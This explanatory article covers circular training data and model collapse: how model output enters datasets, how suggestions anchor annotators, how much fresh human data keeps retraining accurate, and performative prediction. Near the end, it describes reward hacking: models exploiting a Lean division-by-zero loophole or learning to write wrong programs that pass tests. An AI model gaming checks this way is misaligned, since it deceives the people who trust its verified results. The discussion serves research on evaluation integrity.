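# Keeping human observation, expert practice and measurement in the data that train future AI models

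## What makes training data circular?

Data is circular when an earlier AI model has influenced it and developers use it to train or test a later model as if it were independent. The problem has grown with the use of AI. Models write text that ends up on the web, propose answers that people accept, and guide decisions in lending, schooling and medicine, and developers build the next models from the resulting records. Researchers in several fields have therefore proposed keeping a supply of human observation, expert judgement and physical measurement that no earlier model has influenced.

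A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the examples. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph of a mole, with a label, the answer the model should give, such as "benign". Developers train on one part of the collection and keep the rest as test data, to measure how the model does on cases outside its training. Retraining repeats the process with newer records. Language models learn mostly without separate labels, because the next word in a text serves as the answer, but their developers still need labelled examples to test them.

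Ground truth means the labels, measurements or records that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. Remote sensing has used the term since the 1960s (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026, *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*). There it meant a measurement that someone took directly at ground level, as opposed to a reading of an image taken from far away.

### Three routes from a model into the data

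A record is circular with respect to a model if that model influenced it, and independent if no earlier model did. Its content alone does not show whether a model influenced it, since a person may write the same sentence that a chatbot would have produced.

Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, put the same division into a formula. The data available for training in round t is

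C(t) = C(t−1) ∪ G(W(t); H(t)) ∪ G(W(t); H(t) ⊕ f(t−1))

Here C(t−1) is the old collection, W(t) is the state of the world, H(t) is the people who record it, f(t−1) is the previous model, and G is the act of gathering data. The middle term covers what people record by themselves, and the last term covers what they record with the model. Cadei and Internò assume that the middle term stays about the same size from round to round while the last one multiplies. They base this on how cheap model-assisted data is to produce, and they offer no count of real data to support it. If the two terms began equal and the last one doubled each round, only one new record in 33 would be made without the model after five doublings.

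The simplest way for model output to enter training data is through copying. For example, a hotel owner might ask a chatbot for a description of the local beaches and post it, and a year later a developer's web crawler might collect the page as a sample of human writing. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* describes generative AI as contaminating the online data environment in this way. The worry is model collapse, the loss of rare cases and variety when developers train models repeatedly on model output.

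A model can also influence the labels people give. A walker photographs a beetle, a species-identification app suggests a name, and the walker taps "accept". The database now holds an identification under the walker's name, although the walker may have had no opinion before seeing the app's suggestion.

The last way training data becomes circular is through people acting on a model's predictions. Suppose a school uses a model to predict which pupils will fail an exam. Teachers tutor the pupils the model flags, and many of them pass. If the school retrains the model on that year's results, the new version will rate similar pupils as safe, even though they would have failed without tutoring. Performative prediction is the general name for cases where acting on a prediction changes the outcome. Clinical risk scores have the same problem. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) add in *Ground(less)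 Truth* that some decisions prevent the outcome from being observed. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Decisions affected outcomes in this way long before models existed, but the records become circular once a model's prediction influences the decision.

### The Perspective API

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that scores text between 0 and 1 for "toxicity". Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Its model learned from online comments labelled by human annotators, so its ground truth began as human judgement. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop after December 31, 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) responded to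 the closure by reviewing 241 papers that use or study the service, and they found it in use at nearly every stage of building a language model.

Developers first used it as a filter. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored the documents in C4, a large collection of web text, and removed those above a chosen threshold before training. Their strictest threshold left 22% of the documents.

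Others used the scores as labels. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes a method that attaches them to the training text, as raw numbers or as instructions in ordinary language. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) points out that Google's technical report on its PaLM 2 model also mentions Perspective scores in training.

Finally, researchers used Perspective to grade the results. The best-known test, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), consists of about 100,000 sentence openings. A language model completes each one 25 times, and Perspective scores the completions. Gehman and colleagues checked the scorer against their own judgement on small samples, and agreed with it on 88% of 100 human-written documents and 80% of 100 model-generated passages.

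In Jigsaw's early evaluations, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because it named an identity. A filter with that fault deletes harmless sentences about gay people, so the next model has fewer of them to learn from. When Perspective grades that model, it rates harmless completions containing the word "gay" as more toxic, so a model that has inherited the fault and avoids the subject scores better than one that hasn't. Hartmann and colleagues call such errors "invisible at both ends". They argue this from published cases and do not measure how strong the effect is.

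Welbl and colleagues had measured part of it five years earlier by having at least three people rate each sampled text. The raters also found the filtered models less toxic on average. But once the researchers had applied strong measures against toxicity, most of the passages that Perspective still marked as likely toxic were false alarms. Among the outputs of the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% mentioned the word "gay". By Perspective's scores, this model was also more likely to produce toxic text after openings in African-American English than after openings in white-aligned English, with probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters found similar levels for both. This comparison could not have been made with Perspective alone, but it used only 100 samples for each model and dialect, so it cannot exclude a small difference.

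Filtered text can be circular even if people wrote every sentence in it, because a model selected which sentences to keep. A definition of circular data based on cause includes such text, which a detector of AI-written text would miss.

Another weakness of grading by a model was that Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) therefore warns against comparing results from different dates. When researchers rescored Gehman's sentence openings with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

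A circular test can overstate how well a system performs. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, re-sorted the results of search systems from a public competition with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to judge whether a document is relevant to a query. Human assessors confirmed that the re-sorting improved the results. But when the researchers also used Umbrela to evaluate the re-sorted results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a measure of ranking quality whose maximum is 1. The same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. It was sensible to use Umbrela in the search systems, but a mistake to use it to evaluate them as well.

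### The person who approves and the person who observes

A common answer to such worries is to put "a human in the loop". The phrase covers several arrangements, and *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) notes that it is still unsettled who the humans are and where they fit. For training data, the important question is which loop the human is in.

A human in the decision loop approves, corrects or rejects a model's output before it takes effect, as a loan officer does when reviewing a recommendation. The data loop is the cycle in which developers deploy a model, its use affects new records, and they retrain on those records. A human in this loop supplies evidence for the retraining. The loan officer's review may prevent a bad decision, but it adds little to what a later model can learn about borrowers if the officer mostly agrees with the model's recommendations.

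Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much people agree. They recruited 410 annotators online. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, which the annotators sorted under 20 possible themes. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted as ground truth if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by the language model GPT-4 and could ignore them.

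The majority's choices overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people worked without its suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when they saw them, depending on how the screen displayed them. Schroeder and colleagues then graded the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of human labels, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones. The answers scored .47 against the unaided labels and .79 against the labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text.

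The suggestions also changed what a health department would conclude from the labels about people's motives for vaccination. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive when annotators worked unaided, with 4 occurrences, but it appeared 19 times when they saw the suggestions.

Anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, seems a likelier explanation for this than carelessness. Annotators with suggestions were no faster than the others and failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often. They also reported more confidence in their answers. However, the task was subjective and the annotators were crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist anchoring better. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, concludes that the human judgement should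 come before the machine's suggestion.

Taking the suggestions from a different company's model helps less than one might expect. In the same experiment, Meta's Llama model scored .44 against the unaided human labels but .62 against GPT-4's labels. The two models resembled each other more than either resembled the people. This is a reason to define independent data as free of influence from any earlier model, not only the one under test.

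### Is any ground truth independent?

Some scholars would object that this project rests on a naive idea of data. Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months embedded with AI teams, argues in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that data are never raw and that every ground truth is shaped by the team that made it. Högberg and colleagues give examples. One catalogue of craters on Mars counted an impact as "fresh" only if there were images of the spot from before and after it, so some recent craters probably weren't labeled fresh because there was no earlier image. A widely used mushroom dataset puts species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class, and later users cannot tell which ones they were. Even specialists such as radiologists disagree with one another about the same scan, and sometimes with their own earlier readings.

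All of this is correct, and it rules out any proposal that promises a pure record of the world, but the proposals need only records that the model under test and its predecessors did not help to make. The mushroom labels reflect a cautious human choice that is strange for some purposes, but no classifier influenced it, so people can use the labels to find where a classifier departs from that choice. If people had made the labels by approving the classifier's suggestions, much of the disagreement would have vanished before anyone could count it.

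The objection does qualify the definition, because independence is in practice a matter of degree. People who have used AI tools for years may carry the tools' categories into work they do unaided, and record-keeping won't remove that influence. Högberg and colleagues ask dataset makers to document who chose the categories and who applied them. The same document should also record which models took part.

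Independence is also separate from accuracy. Independent labels can be wrong because, as Dietz notes, even highly trained assessors tire, contradict themselves and miss details. Circularity doesn't necessarily make a label wrong, since the walker's app may have named the beetle correctly and the tutored pupils did pass.

Labels copied from a model can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 10% of the time. Human labellers are also wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Measured against these labels, the model appears to be 82% accurate, although it is really 90% accurate. Now suppose the labellers see the model's answer first and copy it four times in five. Their labels are still 90% accurate, because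 the answers they copy are also wrong 10% of the time. But disagreement falls to a fifth of 18%, or 3.6%, so the model appears to be 96.4% accurate.

In practice, a person's errors and a model's errors are seldom completely unrelated. A blurred photograph may mislead both, and even independent labels will then make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. Independent labels also do not correct a bad choice of what to measure, which Guerdan and colleagues treat as a separate fault. Courts commonly use re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending, and it would be a poor one even if no model had ever influenced a bail decision.

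## How much independent data keeps repeated training accurate?

Very little independent data is enough to stop a series of models from degenerating completely. In some models, a single outside data point per round (one cycle of the data loop) is enough. Keeping the models accurate as the world changes takes far more. That amount depends on the fresh share (the fraction of each round's new data that no earlier model influenced) and on what developers do with their old data.

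### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made model collapse widely known. The researchers started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and trained it further on Wikipedia text. They cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next model on this output, which was as large as the original dataset. They continued for nine generations and repeated the whole experiment five times.

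The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that a model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Training on the real text had reduced OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on model-written text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, the increase was minor. The comparison is imperfect because the runs with original text also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

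The writing also got worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repetition might be the cause, so they penalised the models for repeating themselves, but perplexity doubled.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to sampling error. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences that the previous model wrote. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, a model that copies the frequencies exactly will give the disease a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. Common topics can disappear too, though it takes longer. Shumailov and colleagues prove that a process like this ends with a single outcome repeated forever,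 and that each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data.

This proof assumes unlimited rounds of training and models with no other faults. Real models have two more sources of error, which larger samples do not remove. A model may be too simple for the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and the training procedure may miss the best fit.

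### Replacing old data or keeping it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers rarely throw old data away. They trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model's own stories then either replaced the previous training set or were added to everything collected so far, including the originals. Prediction error on held-back stories rose steadily when the new stories replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it.

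A larger training set could have explained the difference, so the researchers also let the purely synthetic set grow to the same size. The models still got worse, but more slowly. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment measured how closely later models matched an initial collection of model output.

Results for other kinds of data were similar but less consistent. A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules got worse under replacement, almost entirely in the first synthetic round, and stayed about level under accumulation. Image models trained on 200,000 photographs of faces ended up producing a single face under replacement. Under accumulation their error still rose, though much more slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Collapse or Thrive* confirms that replacement leads to collapse in three other settings, including the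 further training of language models.

Why accumulation helps is easiest to see in linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round of fitting adds random error. Under replacement, each round adds the full amount, so the squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under accumulation, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds follow. If the developer drops the original data but keeps enlarging the synthetic set, the contributions are 1/i, and their sum grows without limit, but very slowly.

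Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the model's error stays bounded. This is a modest standard, because a pool that receives no new human data can preserve what the first model learned but provides no way to correct that model's mistakes or learn about anything that has happened since.

### A single outside data point

How little outside data can prevent collapse? Jangjoo, Di Sarra and colleagues, in *Lost in Retraining* (2025), which appeared in Physical Review Letters in 2026, answer this for exponential families. These are probability models of the form

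p(x) = exp(θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θₖφₖ(x)) / Z

The φ's are features of the data that the modeller chooses in advance, the θ's are adjustable weights, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The bell curve is an exponential family whose features are x and x². The distribution of a biased coin toss is another, and its only feature is whether the toss came up heads.

The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed data most probable. In an exponential family, this means matching the model's average for each feature to the average in the data. If 60 of 100 tosses are heads, the fitted coin has a 60% chance of heads. In closed-loop learning, the next dataset consists of 100 tosses of the fitted coin. If 57 of them are heads, the next coin has a 57% chance of heads, and the process repeats. The expected change in each round is zero, but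 the estimate wanders at random and eventually reaches 0 or 100%. It then stays there, because a coin that always lands on the same side generates only that result. The chance of ending at all heads is 60%, the share of heads in the original data.

Jangjoo and colleagues then add outside data to every round and find that one point is enough to prevent this. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) adds that this works even when the number of machine-generated points is infinitely larger. With M simulated tosses per round, the random wandering has a variance proportional to 1/M. One real toss pulls the estimate towards the truth by an amount that is also proportional to 1/M. Increasing M weakens both effects at the same rate, so the pull never becomes negligible relative to the wandering.

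A model can avoid collapse in this sense and still be inaccurate. Jangjoo and colleagues also derive how widely the estimates spread in the long run. For a coin with m real tosses per round and very many simulated ones, their equation implies that the model ends up about as accurate as an estimate from 2m + 1 real tosses. With one real toss of a fair coin per round, the model's estimate therefore varies over the whole range from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. A hundred real tosses per round reduce the typical error to about 3.5 percentage points. The model's estimates are worse for rare outcomes. If the true chance of heads is 1% and each round includes one real toss, the model gives heads a probability below 1 in 10,000 in about 85% of rounds.

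Starting from a prior belief about the weights also prevents the collapse, as does regularisation, which penalises extreme weights. But without outside data, both methods leave the estimates spread around the modeller's assumption instead of the truth.

None of this transfers directly to large language models. The derivation holds only if every change in the weights changes the model's output distribution, but large neural networks have many combinations of weights that produce the same output. It also assumes that training finds the exact best fit, while language model developers settle for an approximate one. A model of a coin has only one probability to learn, whereas a language model must learn a distribution over next words for an enormous number of contexts, and one outside sentence covers very few of them. In *Lost in Retraining*, a news article with the same title as the paper, Foffano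 also notes that the models differ from realistic neural networks. According to King's College London, the researchers saw similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and hope to test larger networks.

### How fast a fixed fresh share removes error

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out how quickly fresh data corrects an error that is already in the model. He considers a language model that predicts the next token in a given context. Let P* be the true distribution of next tokens and P(t) the model's distribution after t rounds. A share s of the next round's data comes from the current model, and the rest, f = 1 − s, is fresh. The training data then has the distribution

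Q(t) = (1 − s)P* + sP(t)

Hardt assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so the next model reproduces its training data exactly and P(t+1) = Q(t). Subtracting P* from both sides gives

P(t+1) − P* = s(P(t) − P*)

Each round multiplies the error by s, so after t rounds it is s^t times the initial error. With a fresh share of 10%, s is 0.9. Since 0.9^22 is just under 0.1, the error falls tenfold in 22 rounds.

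The result is very different when developers keep all past data. Suppose the pool holds N(t) units of data, and each round adds r fresh units and g units from the current model. The current model already matches the pool, so its output leaves the pool's distribution unchanged. Only the fresh units move it, and they make up r/N(t+1) of the enlarged pool:

P(t+1) − P* = (1 − r/N(t+1))(P(t) − P*)

If r and g stay constant, the pool grows and each fresh batch is a smaller part of it. If 10% of each round's new data is fresh, the fresh data added in round 1,000 is only about one ten-thousandth of the pool. Multiplying the factors for each round gives an error that falls roughly as t^(−f). With f = 0.1, a tenfold reduction requires t^0.1 = 10, or about 10^10 rounds.

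| Fresh share | Rounds to cut the error tenfold, using only the latest round's data | Rounds needed when all past data stay in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | about 100 |
| 20% | 11 | about 100,000 |
| 10% | 22 | about 10^10 |
| 6% | 38 | about 5 × 10^16 |
| 1% | 230 | about 10^100 |

The right-hand column gives orders of magnitude, because the exact numbers also depend on the size of the starting pool.

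Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping old data helps, but with a different kind of error. In their experiments no fresh data arrived, and the old data protected the models against sampling error. Hardt's equations have no sampling error, and the old data slows the correction of an early mistake because it is full of copies of that mistake. A developer who could tell human records from model output could keep every fresh record from the first round on, but only the latest model's output. By Hardt's formula, this cuts the error tenfold in 7 rounds with the same 10% of fresh data per round.

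The share of fresh data can shrink from round to round. Hardt shows that when each model trains only on the latest round's data, the error still goes to zero if the sum of the fresh shares over all rounds grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. It fails in Cadei and Internò's scenario, where the number of human records stays constant while the number of model-assisted records doubles every round. If the two numbers start out equal and the assisted records only repeat the model's output, about 21% of the initial error remains permanently.

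Hardt's calculation assumes the share of fresh data is known, but developers may overestimate it. Two calculations not in his paper show what happens when some of the fresh data is fake and when the truth changes.

Suppose a developer believes that 10% of each round's data is human, but 40% of that tenth is the current model's output. The true human share is 6%, so each round multiplies the error by 0.94 instead of 0.9. Reducing the error tenfold then takes 38 rounds instead of 22. If the pool keeps all data from earlier rounds, the same reduction takes about 5 × 10^16 rounds instead of about 10^10.

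Now suppose that the truth moves by a distance d each round, always in the same direction, as when prices rise or a new word spreads. Retraining shrinks the existing gap by a factor of s, and then the world adds d to it:

new gap = s × old gap + d

The gap levels off at d/(1 − s), which is d/f. With a fresh share of 10%, the model ends up ten rounds' worth of change behind the world and stays there however long training continues.

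An archive of old human text cannot replace the fresh data here. It pulls the model towards the world as it was when people wrote the text, so the gap grows by d every round. Keeping all the data in one pool is hardly better, because old records increasingly outweigh new ones. With a 10% fresh share, a model trained this way would be about 91 rounds behind after 100 rounds. An archive from before the spread of chatbots is still valuable for facts that do not change, and for checking whether a model has lost them.

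### When the assumptions fail

Hardt's equations describe models that learn from unlimited data. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, tested small training sets. They retrained image generators for six rounds on pictures of clothing and accessories, mixing fresh images with the previous model's output and randomly distorting part of that output. After the last round, an automatic classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, the rare category, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share.

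The distortion made some pictures of other items look enough like bags for the classifier to accept them, and it made typical bags look less typical. A developer who only counted bags would have seen nothing wrong. These training sets were tiny (the main experiments used 128 examples), so the results are weak evidence about a language model trained on trillions of tokens. But even a huge dataset may contain only a few examples of a rare disease or a minor dialect.

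The fresh data also has to cover every context that matters. Hardt's equation applies to each context separately, so an average fresh share of 10% can hide large differences between contexts. If only 1% of the data for questions about contract law in a small country is fresh, about 80% of the error on those questions remains after 22 rounds. If none is fresh, all of the error remains. Hardt's equations leave out the possibility that a neural network may carry over some of what it learns from one context to another, but such transfer is unreliable for facts that hold in only one place.

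Another assumption is that the human source is unbiased. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) shows that if the human data has a constant bias, the models converge to the biased distribution as reliably as they would to the true one. If collectors gradually correct the bias, the models approach the true distribution, but no faster than the bias shrinks.

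Hardt assumes that synthetic data reflects the model's learned probabilities, but people often run language models at a low "temperature", which makes likely words even more likely. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when synthetic data replaced earlier data, error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) includes temperature in its equations. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares its probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If a coin's true chance of heads is 60% and the fresh share is 10%, the model settles at about 96% heads. With a fresh share of 50%, it still settles at 75%. Fresh data keeps the model from reaching 100%, but can't bring it back to 60% as long as every round of training exaggerates the probability of the more likely side.

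Marchi and colleagues also prove that training stays stable if the ratio of human to synthetic data is high enough, and the ratio they require depends on the probability of the rarest outcome. With a temperature of 1, no training error and a rarest outcome of 1 in 1,000, their proof requires about two million human records for each synthetic one. They don't show that less human data would fail, and under the same conditions Hardt's equation converges with any positive share of fresh data, so the two million figure reflects the method of proof more than a real need.

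### Why theorists disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Shumailov and colleagues say it begins when rare cases disappear, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for an error that keeps growing. The image models that stopped drawing glasses had begun to collapse by the first definition, but they are hard to classify by the second because their error rose slowly.

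The type of model also matters. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, attribute the conflicting experimental results to differences in model architecture and in the proportion of real data. The clearest demonstration is Barzilai and Shamir's *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), which studies repeated maximum likelihood estimation with accumulating data. A model trains on n real examples, generates n more, retrains on all of them, and repeats the process. After T rounds, only about 1/T of the data is real.

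Barzilai and Shamir prove that a smooth model, one whose output changes only slightly when its parameters change slightly, very probably stays close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of examples per round needs to grow only very slowly with the number of rounds. This is because, much as in the linear case, later batches make up ever smaller parts of the pool and their errors partly cancel.

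They then construct a model that learns well from real data but can fail as soon as it retrains on its own output. In this example, the real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. After the first round, the model is almost perfect, but it gives a tiny probability to numbers between 2 and 3. When it generates n new examples, there is a fair chance that at least one falls in that range. The model family can place an extremely narrow spike exactly on such a point, which raises the likelihood so much that the next model, fitted by maximum likelihood, puts up to about 6% of its probability there. The resulting error does not shrink as n grows, although the first model's error does. Keeping all the original data in the training pool does not prevent this.

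Barzilai and Shamir call these constructions artificial and think such failures are unlikely in models without these abrupt jumps. They also believe that neural networks mostly satisfy their smoothness conditions, at least approximately. They have not proved this, but their judgement makes sudden collapse in a well-kept pool seem unlikely. Like other results on accumulation without fresh data, their guarantee is only that the model stays about as accurate as its first n real examples made it, provided the world does not change.

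Wang and colleagues add fresh data to the pool in every round, as Hardt does, but they also account for limited samples. Suppose a model's error falls as n^(−p) when it is trained on n real examples. They prove that after t rounds of training on the mixed pool, with a fresh share of f, the error falls at least as fast as the slower of t^(−p) and t^(−f), apart from a logarithmic factor when p and f are equal. When f is smaller than p, this gives the same exponent that Hardt found by a different route. The agreement makes it more credible that pools that keep old data correct their errors slowly. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, the measured rates roughly matched the prediction.

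They also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. In each of 50 rounds, they trained it further on 1,024 blocks of text, of which none, 10% or all were real. Without real text, the variety of its output fell almost to zero. With 10%, its output stayed varied and its predictions of real text kept improving. But each round used only new blocks, and older data affected the model only through the parameters it had already learned, so the test resembles the fast case in the table more than the slow one.

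Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover cross-entropy, the error measure that language model developers normally minimise. They also acknowledge that it treats every record as either human or synthetic, although much writing now passes back and forth between a person and a model. The language models that Shumailov, Gerstgrasser, Wang and their colleagues trained had at most 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The theory gives good reason to expect that some fresh data prevents the worst outcomes in large models too, but it does not give a percentage that a developer could adopt.

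### Predictions that change the outcome

Repeated training on model-written text is a special case of performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues set out the theory in 2020 and distinguished two goals. A prediction is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it is correct once people have reacted to it. It is performatively optimal if its error after people react is as small as possible. A prediction can meet one of these goals without meeting the other.

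Hardt studies a simple version in which the average outcome for a case x is

a × q(x) + b × h(x)

Here h(x) is the model's prediction and b is how strongly it influences the outcome. The other term, a × q(x), is what the outcome would be without that influence, and Hardt calls q the stable signal. Retraining replaces h with the whole expression. If b is between −1 and 1, the predictions approach the stable point a × q(x)/(1 − b), and each round multiplies the remaining distance by b.

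Suppose the school that tutors pupils whom a model flags as likely to fail has a group with a 60% risk of failing without help. Each percentage point of predicted risk brings enough tutoring to lower the actual risk by half a point, so b is −0.5. If the model predicts a 60% risk, 30% of the pupils fail. The retrained model predicts 30%, so the school tutors them less and 45% fail. With further retraining, the failure rate goes to 37.5%, then about 41%, and eventually settles at 40%. The model's prediction of 40% is then stable and correct, but the pupils would still have a 60% risk of failing if the tutoring stopped.

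In Hardt's example of positive feedback, clicks on a platform depend 90% on how prominently the model displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining still converges to quality, whereas earlier theory mostly required the model's influence to be small. The remaining distance to it shrinks by 10% each round, so a tenfold reduction again takes 22 rounds.

If b is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions prevents this if it is strong enough for the value of b. The penalised model settles on a multiple of the stable signal, so it ranks cases correctly but gets the absolute numbers wrong. A video site can work with a correct ranking, but a hospital deciding whether a treatment is worth its side effects needs the actual risk.

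Even the ranking can be wrong if the model influences some cases more than others. Suppose two videos would get 10 and 8 minutes of viewing without the model's influence, and that b is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Their stable predictions are 10 and 8/(1 − 0.5) = 16 minutes, so the model ranks the worse video higher.

In principle, one can calculate the stable signal from the predictions. In the school example, the prediction changes by −30 points and then by +15. The ratio of the changes is −0.5, which is b, and with b one can recover the original 60%. But Hardt shows that this no longer works if the underlying risk or people's reactions change between rounds, since the ratio then mixes those changes with the model's influence. A holdout set, here randomly chosen pupils whom the teachers treat without seeing the model's prediction, measures the risk unaffected by the predictions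 without relying on the equation.

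## Which ground truth needs people, and which can come from instruments or proofs?

The fresh data in these equations can come from any source that tracks the truth and that no earlier model influenced, such as a thermometer or a proof checker. People are harder to replace when the question is what someone wants, or when experts must judge something that nobody can test yet. People also decide what to measure or prove, even when a machine does the rest.

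### Learning from rewards that a machine can check

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data limits what AI can learn. If an expert scores a model's proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the model learns what the expert expects to work and cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They call such scoring "prejudgement" and want to replace it with grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment after the model has acted. A tutoring program could learn from exam results, and a program that designs materials from their measured strength.

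Their argument also applies to human records made without AI. A model trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have described physics in Newton's terms, and more text from the same period would not have taken it further. Physicists got beyond Newton by making predictions and testing them.

A checkable reward trains a model in a simple way. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to prove a theorem, and a checking program accepts two. Accepted attempts get a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, training then changes the model's parameters in the direction

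Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇log p(yᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt yᵢ, r̄ is the average reward, and ∇log p(yᵢ) is the direction of change that makes that attempt more likely. The two accepted proofs have a weight of +0.75 and the six failures a weight of −0.25, so without any human labels, the model becomes more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones.

If all eight attempts fail, each gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight about 99% of the time. This is one reason to start with human examples, which train the model until it sometimes succeeds. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. According to Silver and Sutton, it then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach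 medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

People therefore wrote only about 0.1% of those proofs. If that were the share of fresh data in Hardt's equation for training on the latest round's data, an error would take about 2,300 rounds to shrink tenfold. But the equation assumes that the synthetic data is unfiltered model output, whereas the proof checker rejects every invalid proof. The checker's verdicts add information from outside the model, so model-written proofs can improve the next model. However, the checker doesn't preserve variety, and a model could pass every check using the same few techniques.

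AI has made rapid progress on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, describes a similar result on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day, and GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of them correctly at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the proof came via Anthropic's model Claude and is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

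### What a check can miss

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. In Lean's standard mathematical library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so one can prove that there is a number x for which 1/x = 0, which is false in ordinary mathematics. A model given a badly translated problem may find such a loophole and earn the full reward.

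Program tests are weaker than proofs because they try only some inputs. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 1% of incorrect ones. If 20% of a model's programs are correct, about 96% of those that pass are correct. On harder tasks, where only 1% of its programs are correct, about half of those that pass are wrong. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it rewards any program that passes, which teaches the model to write the kinds of wrong program that the tests miss.

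SWE-Bench tests whether AI can fix problems in real software. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that its automatic graders accept. He argues more broadly that most work has no good automatic check outside the real world. The internet holds plenty of commentary on how to negotiate or run a company, but few step-by-step records of people doing either. Simulations cannot supply the missing data if nobody can predict how customers or voters will react. He concludes that AI companies will have to deploy their models to get this data.

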